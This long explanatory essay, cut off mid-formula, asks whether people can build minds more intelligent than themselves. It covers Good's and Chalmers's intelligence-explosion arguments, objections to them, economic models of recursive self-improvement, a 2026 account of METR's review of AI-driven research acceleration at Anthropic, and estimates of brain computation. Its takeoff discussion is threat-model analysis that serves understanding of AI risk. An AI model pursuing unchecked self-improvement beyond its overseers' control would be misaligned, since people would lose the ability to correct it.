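The programmers who write the strongest chess engines lose to them, as other people do. This is hard to reconcile with the old intuition that a product can't have anything its maker lacks, so that nobody could make a mind better than their own. Descartes relied on a similar principle, that a cause contains at least as much reality as its effect, when he argued for the existence of God. People don't apply the intuition to strength, since cranes lift more than their builders can. Intelligence seems different because a designer apparently has to understand the design.

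Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replied that if Lovelace meant machines never surprise us, she was wrong. They often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. Knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it. Chess players know the rules, for example, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Turing also proposed building a machine that would start out something like a child's mind and learn from a teacher. He expected the teacher to have very little idea of what was going on inside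 it.

### A program that outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that after eight to ten hours of play, his checkers (draughts) program could play a better game than he could. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. Samuel did not know the right weights, so he had the program find them. It compared its first score for a position with the score it got after looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference.

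Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous. Samuel disagreed in the same journal later that year. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will of its own, and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in.

Samuel was right that everything the program did followed from its instructions and the games it played. But he had written a procedure for finding good weights, which he could do without knowing the weights or being very good at checkers. Training a neural network works the same way on a far larger scale, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess starting from only the rules. If an ability like this counts as something the makers put in, then makers can put in abilities they don't have themselves.

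A learning process needs some way to tell better results from worse ones, such as who won a game of checkers. Recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one (anyone can check whether a key opens a lock), so people can train a machine past their own level wherever they can check the results. Where they can't, as with a political decision whose effects take decades to appear, the old intuition that people can't build something more intelligent than themselves is still somewhat plausible.

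### Good's argument and Chalmers's stricter version

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could build a better one than they can. That machine could build a better one still, and the series would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

His argument has a gap. Thousands of people work together to design AI systems, relying on chip factories and a century of mathematics, so a machine could be a better designer than any one of them and still be worse than all of them together.

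In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument premise by premise so that critics can see which claims they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

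1. Unless something stops them, people will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon, unless something stops it.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon, unless something stops it.
4. So, unless something stops it, there will be AI++.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. These timescales are cautious by the standards of the field. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

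Chalmers argues that people will build AI because a computer could emulate a brain. He also argues that evolution produced human minds without intelligence or foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Someone who rejects this step would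 have to hold that human intelligence is already at or near the highest possible level, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at our own level. Chalmers finds neither view plausible, though he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

The step to AI++ needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that built it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious structural problem for his argument. He replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects, as the difference between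 Turing and an average person did.

The percentages assume a scale of intelligence, which is hard to justify, as the first section explained. Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't need such a scale. It requires a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers. Gains in that ability must also improve other abilities. Otherwise, a machine might become extremely good at writing software but hardly any better at medicine or diplomacy, and the explosion would be limited to software.

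Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for whatever could stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He divides them into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters, in which people or machines decide not to build the next system, or somebody prevents them from building it.

He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. Objections to the proportionality thesis are not defeaters in his sense, because a defeater blocks an existing ability, and a mind that can't improve on itself has no such ability to block.

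### What a mind gains from running on computers

A neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A computer may need many operations to do what one neuron does, so it wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster than a brain. But its owners can buy more or faster chips to increase its computing power, which nobody can do for a brain.

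Copying matters at least as much. Training a surgeon takes about thirty years, counting childhood, and the next surgeon takes another thirty. A trained neural network is a file that anyone with enough hardware can copy in minutes. Its memory can be exact and as large as its owners will pay for. Copies can also share what they learn. Developers already train networks by running many copies on different data, averaging the changes to their parameters, and updating every copy with the result. People have to share experience by talking, which is much slower and leaves out most of the experience.

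In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing at recent rates for another decade, it would be possible to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people.

Suppose there were a million copies of a system as capable as a good researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. In a year, they would do ten million person-years of thinking. The benchmark for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues propose involves about 100,000 person-years, which the copies would complete in under four days.

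Putting in the hours is not the same as getting the results. Take a ten-year project to develop a drug, in which six years go on thinking and four on waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. Thinking ten times faster cuts the six years to 0.6, so the project takes 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave four. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. If a share p of some work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

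1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If greater intelligence makes 60% of research work 10 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 2.2 times faster. However much that 60% speeds up, the whole can't become more than 2.5 times faster. More intelligent researchers might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, which would raise this limit. But a study of how patients are doing after five years would still take at least five years.

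Adding more copies also doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The group would finish ten times faster than a person, but no faster than a single copy. And because a million copies of one mind have the same blind spots, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the opinion of one.

### Limits on any mind

No mind could think its way past some limits.

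- Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and a typical processor gets through some 200 million clock cycles in that time. A mind spread over a planet would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally.
- At room temperature, erasing one bit of information uses at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Computing needs energy and gives off heat, however good the design.
- In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days.
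- If a problem takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Non-computable problems stay out of reach at any speed.
- Some tasks have a ceiling. A superintelligence that played noughts and crosses against a careful ten-year-old would get a draw.

No mind can deduce the result of an experiment from data that don't bear on it. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain, for example, that it would cure ageing.

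All these limits apply to people too, and they don't imply that human intelligence is near the maximum. Human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through the birth canal, and neither has anything to do with the limits of thought. As Chalmers says, it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the upper limit of intelligence.

### Objections from Chollet and Thorstad

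François Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Billions of human brains have existed, and none of them, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than its own. In his view, most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools, institutions and other people. Civilisation as a whole might build AI, but a single machine somewhat cleverer than a person could no more design its own successor than a single clever person could. Civilisation already improves itself, since science produces better tools for doing science, but Chollet argues that progress has been roughly linear because the remaining problems get harder as scientists solve the easier ones.

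This objection is strong against Good's original wording but weaker against the idea that people can build something more intelligent than any one of them, because Chollet allows that civilisation might do it. The machine would not be working alone either, since developers would train it on much of what civilisation has written down and could run enough copies to make up a research community. Brains matter as well as surroundings, since chimpanzees raised in human families have never learned algebra. As for linear progress, past discoveries did little to increase the number of scientists, who still took decades to grow up and qualify. If a discovery in AI lets a company run twice as many AI researchers the next month, past experience may be a poor guide.

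In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating for a very long time, an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly good evidence. He points to research showing that good ideas get harder to find. Economists estimated, for example, that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. One slow component can also hold back the rest. And exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains, as in the ratings of chess programs.

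In sustained hyperbolic growth, a quantity's growth rate keeps rising until the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call this a strong assumption. They expect growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve at some point, as it does in nature, but they don't know where. It could be below human level or very far above it. Superintelligence needs only a limited number of improvements (49 in the earlier example), so even if growth must end, it could still last long enough to produce superintelligence.

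### When self-improvement speeds up

Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's efficiency takes a year, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Better AI also makes research faster. Progress speeds up if each doubling makes research more than 1.5 times as fast as it was before.

| Research speeds up with each doubling by a factor of | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Strength of the feedback |
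|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 15, 19, 23, 29 | 33 years | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 3.8 years | 1.42 |

At a factor of 1.2, AI speeds up research with each doubling, but progress still slows because the problems get harder even faster. At a factor of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years, though in reality some limit would stop this first. The growing difficulty of research doesn't rule out an explosion, but it sets a minimum for how much AI must help.

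The last column uses the measure of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It gives the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the rate at which researchers add further efficiency. Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and C is the capability of AI systems. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity before the comma when the quantity after it rises by 1 per cent. ε(Ȧ, A) measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and in ordinary industries it is well below 1. The product represents the new loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and so better at finding further algorithms. "Self-sustaining" means progress would accelerate even if companies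 hired no more people and bought no more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the strength of the loop. In recent years, AI companies have about tripled their research effort annually, and algorithmic efficiency has also about tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research productivity, which requires growth of about 15 per cent a point with continuous compounding. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that productivity has grown by about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared, so 7 points would not quite double it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

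The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. The threshold rises if research effort has grown faster than they assume.

The loop can also slow down after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, which even the best programmer can make only twice as fast. AI might also accelerate only work that is easy to check, such as optimising code. This is a version of Chalmers's worry that an ability can amplify itself without improving other abilities. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. In a note for METR (2026),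 a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists behind the loop model write that they don't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. None was at AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

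The index measures who does the work, not how fast it advances. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's output, and notes that others at METR disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how the people checking the code have become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law.

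Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models already had.

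METR also spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, and published its results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

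The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research has serious weaknesses. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions.

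The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose each unit of progress made with people and chips leads to another half unit through better AI, which leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength x below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x), as long as companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate. A loop of strength 0.5 gives a doubling, and their estimate of 9 per cent a point corresponds to about 0.59, which gives a factor of 2.4. So a doubled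 pace is consistent with a loop that would die out if companies stopped adding people and chips. With a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising, from two to four times and beyond, even if the numbers of people and chips grew no faster, and one year of data can't show that. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

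On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position and stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document dated 9 November states, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

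### Has the singularity begun?

Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and others in the industry have since made similar claims. Whether they are right depends largely on what they mean. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which technological change becomes ever faster and harder to predict, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. One could argue that the loose sense already applies, and physics rules out the strict one. "Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. According to the METR note on the loop model, some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or research without people.

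In Good's sense, which Chalmers adopts, a singularity consists of machines designing better machines, which then design even better ones. This had not begun by November 2026. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people still led most of the company's research and that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

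Early signs of the motivational defeaters that Chalmers expected have also appeared. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides when the work is good enough to go on. In any case, a six-week delay would only postpone the next step, for which Chalmers's argument allows decades.

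## How much computing power it would take

The human brain is the only system that certainly has human-level intelligence, so people use the brain and its history to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. The three common estimates differ enormously because each assumes that the builders start with something different.

| Estimate | Computation | What the builders must already have |
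|---|---|---|
| Running an adult brain | about 10^15 FLOP/s | a finished program that does what an adult's brain does |
| Learning over a lifetime | about 10^24 FLOP | a newborn's brain structure and way of learning, and a childhood's worth of experience |
| Re-running evolution | about 10^41 FLOP | surroundings that reward intelligence, and perhaps luck |

### Running a brain

When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to thousands of other neurons through junctions called synapses. A strong synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage more than a weak one does. The usual way to estimate the brain's computation is to count how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and decide how many operations each arrival is worth. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, did this after consulting more than 30 experts:

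10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike a second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second

10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One operation is enough if a spike only adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications, such as a spike's effect rising and fading over several milliseconds.

Many older estimates used a much higher firing rate. Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. But recordings suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and the recordings tend to pick up the busiest cells. Energy use also suggests a low rate, since by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take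 more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With one signal a second instead of 100, Bostrom's figure falls to 2.5 × 10^15.

The roboticist Hans Moravec instead based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. By comparing it with computer programs that did similar work, he estimated that the retina does the equivalent of about 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at about 10^14 calculations a second. The method's weakness is that it assumes the rest of the brain is like the retina, where signals flow almost entirely in one direction. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight for that reason, and notes that some recent models of retinal neurons imply higher numbers.

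The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^17, but takes the lower figure from Moravec. Most of the others multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so an error in that approach would make them all wrong.

Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This gives a rough ceiling on the computing power needed to match it. Carlsmith doesn't regard limits of this kind as conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely (less than 10 per cent) that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right program.

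Estimates based on the brain suggest how much computing power would be enough to match it, but a program might need less. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder could learn from the count how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but not whether a better design could use half as many. Evolution had to build brains out of living cells, and a program that does the same tasks could work quite differently.

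### One brain on one chip

Nvidia's B200, a chip made for AI data centres, performs about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip is more than fast enough to run a brain. At the top of his range, it would take about 45 chips.

A program that worked like a brain would also have to store the strength of every synapse. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses need 100 terabytes, and a B200 has about 0.19 terabytes of memory. Storing them all would therefore take over 500 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

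Bostrom expected speed to run out before memory, because he assumed that each synapse would need about 100 operations a second and probably about one byte of memory. At one spike a second, the simulation needs a hundredth of that speed but the same amount of memory, so memory could run out first. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, or anything close to it, so the program had to recompute the simulated anatomy at every time step.

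### What if each neuron is a network?

The weakest assumption in the synapse count is that a neuron just adds up its inputs. Most synapses are on dendrites, the branches that carry signals to the cell body, and signals on the same branch can amplify one another before they reach it.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, fed random input to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They trained artificial networks to predict the model's response, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers. According to *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, imitating one real neuron takes about 600 to 900 artificial ones. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. Without its effects, a network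 with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith scaled this up to a whole brain. The seven-layer version performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is two million times his central estimate and would require about 900,000 B200s.

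Later work has greatly reduced this figure. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the networks were almost as accurate with four layers as with seven, and that the seven-layer version has 9.2 million parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a different design that accurately predicts the behavior of the same kind of simulated neuron with only 8,104 parameters. It needs fewer because it first adds up the inputs on each branch, roughly as a real dendrite might. At two operations per parameter per millisecond, plus some for handling the inputs, simulating one neuron takes about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s and simulating a brain takes about 2 × 10^18.

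Even that figure is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical one. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, with about four inputs each. If only the cortical neurons need that much computation, the total is about 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith also reports a more general argument for a modest figure, from Dario Amodei. Amodei was then advising Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith worked for, and now runs Anthropic. Dendrites branch like a tree, so they can't combine signals in more places than they have inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and each more complicated step takes ten. A neuron without branches then needs 1,010 operations per time step, and one with ten branches needs 1,120. Even a neuron with as many branches as inputs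 needs only about eleven times as many operations as one without branches. The experts Carlsmith asked were mostly sympathetic to the argument, though one was sceptical.

That reduction, however, applies to each time step. Carlsmith's basic estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less. If a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, it needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any complications are added. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether these constant updates are necessary.

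So the study of single neurons is a good reason to take the upper part of Carlsmith's range seriously, and perhaps to go ten times beyond it, but it is no longer a good reason to accept the estimate of 10^21. The study also set a demanding test, since the brain may not depend on the exact voltage of each neuron. And a neuron that is hard to predict isn't necessarily performing a sophisticated computation. Carlsmith points out that needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

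### Learning over a lifetime

Running a trained network is cheap compared with training it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a photograph, but whose training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. For a person, the equivalent of training is growing up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a brain gets through

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

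by the time its owner is a fairly experienced adult. With Carlsmith's full range, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26.

AI companies passed the central estimate for one lifetime some time ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 lifetimes, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, or 500 lifetimes. The Grok 4 figure is also five times the top of Carlsmith's range. Ten thousand B200s running at 40 per cent of full speed would perform one lifetime's computation in about 31 hours.

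If the computation a brain does in a lifetime were enough for human-level AI, GPT-4 should have had human-level intelligence, but by most definitions it didn't. Either brains do more computation than Carlsmith thinks, or training a language model uses computation less efficiently than a child's brain does, or a child starts with something the models lack. The last two could both be true. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in training, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

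The lifetime estimate is weakest in how it treats what a child starts with, because it leaves out everything that evolution did beforehand. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't list the strengths of 10^14 synapses. But it could still contain very good learning rules, a useful brain layout and the right drives.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom argued that the inborn part of the brain's design is fairly simple. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's cortex that normally handles sound, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same general-purpose tissue can learn such different jobs, the genes probably don't specify each job in detail. Bostrom acknowledged that this isn't true of the whole brain. People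 who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, can't form new memories of events, and no other part takes over. Even a simple design can also be very hard to discover if nobody knows where to look.

If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, passing 10^24 FLOP means that a lifetime's worth of computation is no longer the obstacle, but researchers may still lack a learning method or a source of experience that would turn this much computation into a mind.

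### Re-running evolution

Somebody who doesn't know how a newborn brain works could try to find out the way nature did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning behind this hope in steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it isn't extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. If it isn't extremely hard for a blind process, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
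4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Moravec compared the situation to flight, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. But the third step relies on confidence in engineers, which needs separate evidence. In the other version of the argument, the engineers don't need to be clever, because they could run evolution again on a fast enough computer.

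Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated in 2020 that this would take about 10^41 FLOP, counting the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived since neurons first appeared. That is about 10^25 FLOP/s, across the whole animal kingdom, for more than 300 million years.

Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions give a similar estimate. They assume that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects, over a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds). Simulating them with the simplest models, at about one operation per neuron per second, would take 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Very detailed models would take about 3 × 10^51. They estimate that a computer would need a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to finish in a year, though their inputs imply a low end of about 10^34.

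A B200 uses about 1,000 watts, so it performs about 2.2 × 10^12 operations per joule. At that rate, 10^41 operations take about 4.5 × 10^28 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so the project would need about 75 million years of the world's energy use. This figure reflects the inefficiency of today's chips more than the limits set by physics. If each operation erased one bit at the theoretical minimum energy, the same work would take about half a year of the world's energy use, although ordinary arithmetic erases many more bits than that.

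Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection often favoured brains that used less energy over more capable ones. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such inefficiencies would save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they can't tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. Getting from 10^41 down to the scale of Grok 4's training run would take a saving of about 14 orders of magnitude. However, the estimate leaves out the computing power needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which already existed in nature.

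The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, reached a much lower estimate of about 200 years of the world's energy use. He assumed that simulating and testing one creature with a brain like ours would take 10^17 joules, then multiplied by a million to cover all the individuals, generations, species and failed attempts. He rightly calls the million very optimistic, since a thousand generations of a thousand creatures would use it up. But his energy figure per creature looks far too high for current chips. If a whole human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, running it on B200s would use about 4.5 × 10^11 joules, some 200,000 times less than he assumed. A million such lifetimes would use less than a thousandth of the world's annual energy use.

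So whether artificial evolution is absurd or merely expensive depends almost entirely on how many lives it takes, and nobody knows that.

### Would evolution succeed twice?

Evolving intelligence may take more than 10^41 FLOP, though people often treat that figure as an upper limit because that much computation has worked once. It may have worked only because the Earth was lucky. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had succeeded there, exactly as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures. It undermines the second step of the argument above, because we can't infer directly from our own existence whether evolving intelligence is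 easy.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Your chance of being in one of those rooms was 100 per cent if the coin landed heads and 1 per cent if it landed tails, so heads is about 99 per cent likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it makes the odds even.

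Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption tells us to strongly favour worlds in which many planets produce observers like us, so we can all but dismiss the one-in-10^1000 possibility. This seems too easy, because the same principle would make us certain that infinitely many people like us exist, as long as we initially gave the idea any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look at what we can learn from the history of life without the principle.

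Evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems is probably not extremely hard, because intelligence also evolved outside our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows took another route, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. A selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't explain why they would also find it in octopuses.

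This doesn't rule out that nervous systems themselves evolved by a stroke of luck in an ancestor that octopuses and people share. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but that is weak evidence that evolving it takes luck, since the first species to get there may keep others from following.

The other evidence is that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to appear, as the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out. The time intelligence takes to evolve has no obvious connection to the sun's lifetime. If it usually evolved quickly, it would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never produce it.

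But timing also limits how many lucky breaks there can have been. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth might have remained habitable until about 5.6 billion. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed as early as we did is therefore

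(4.5 / 5.6)^n

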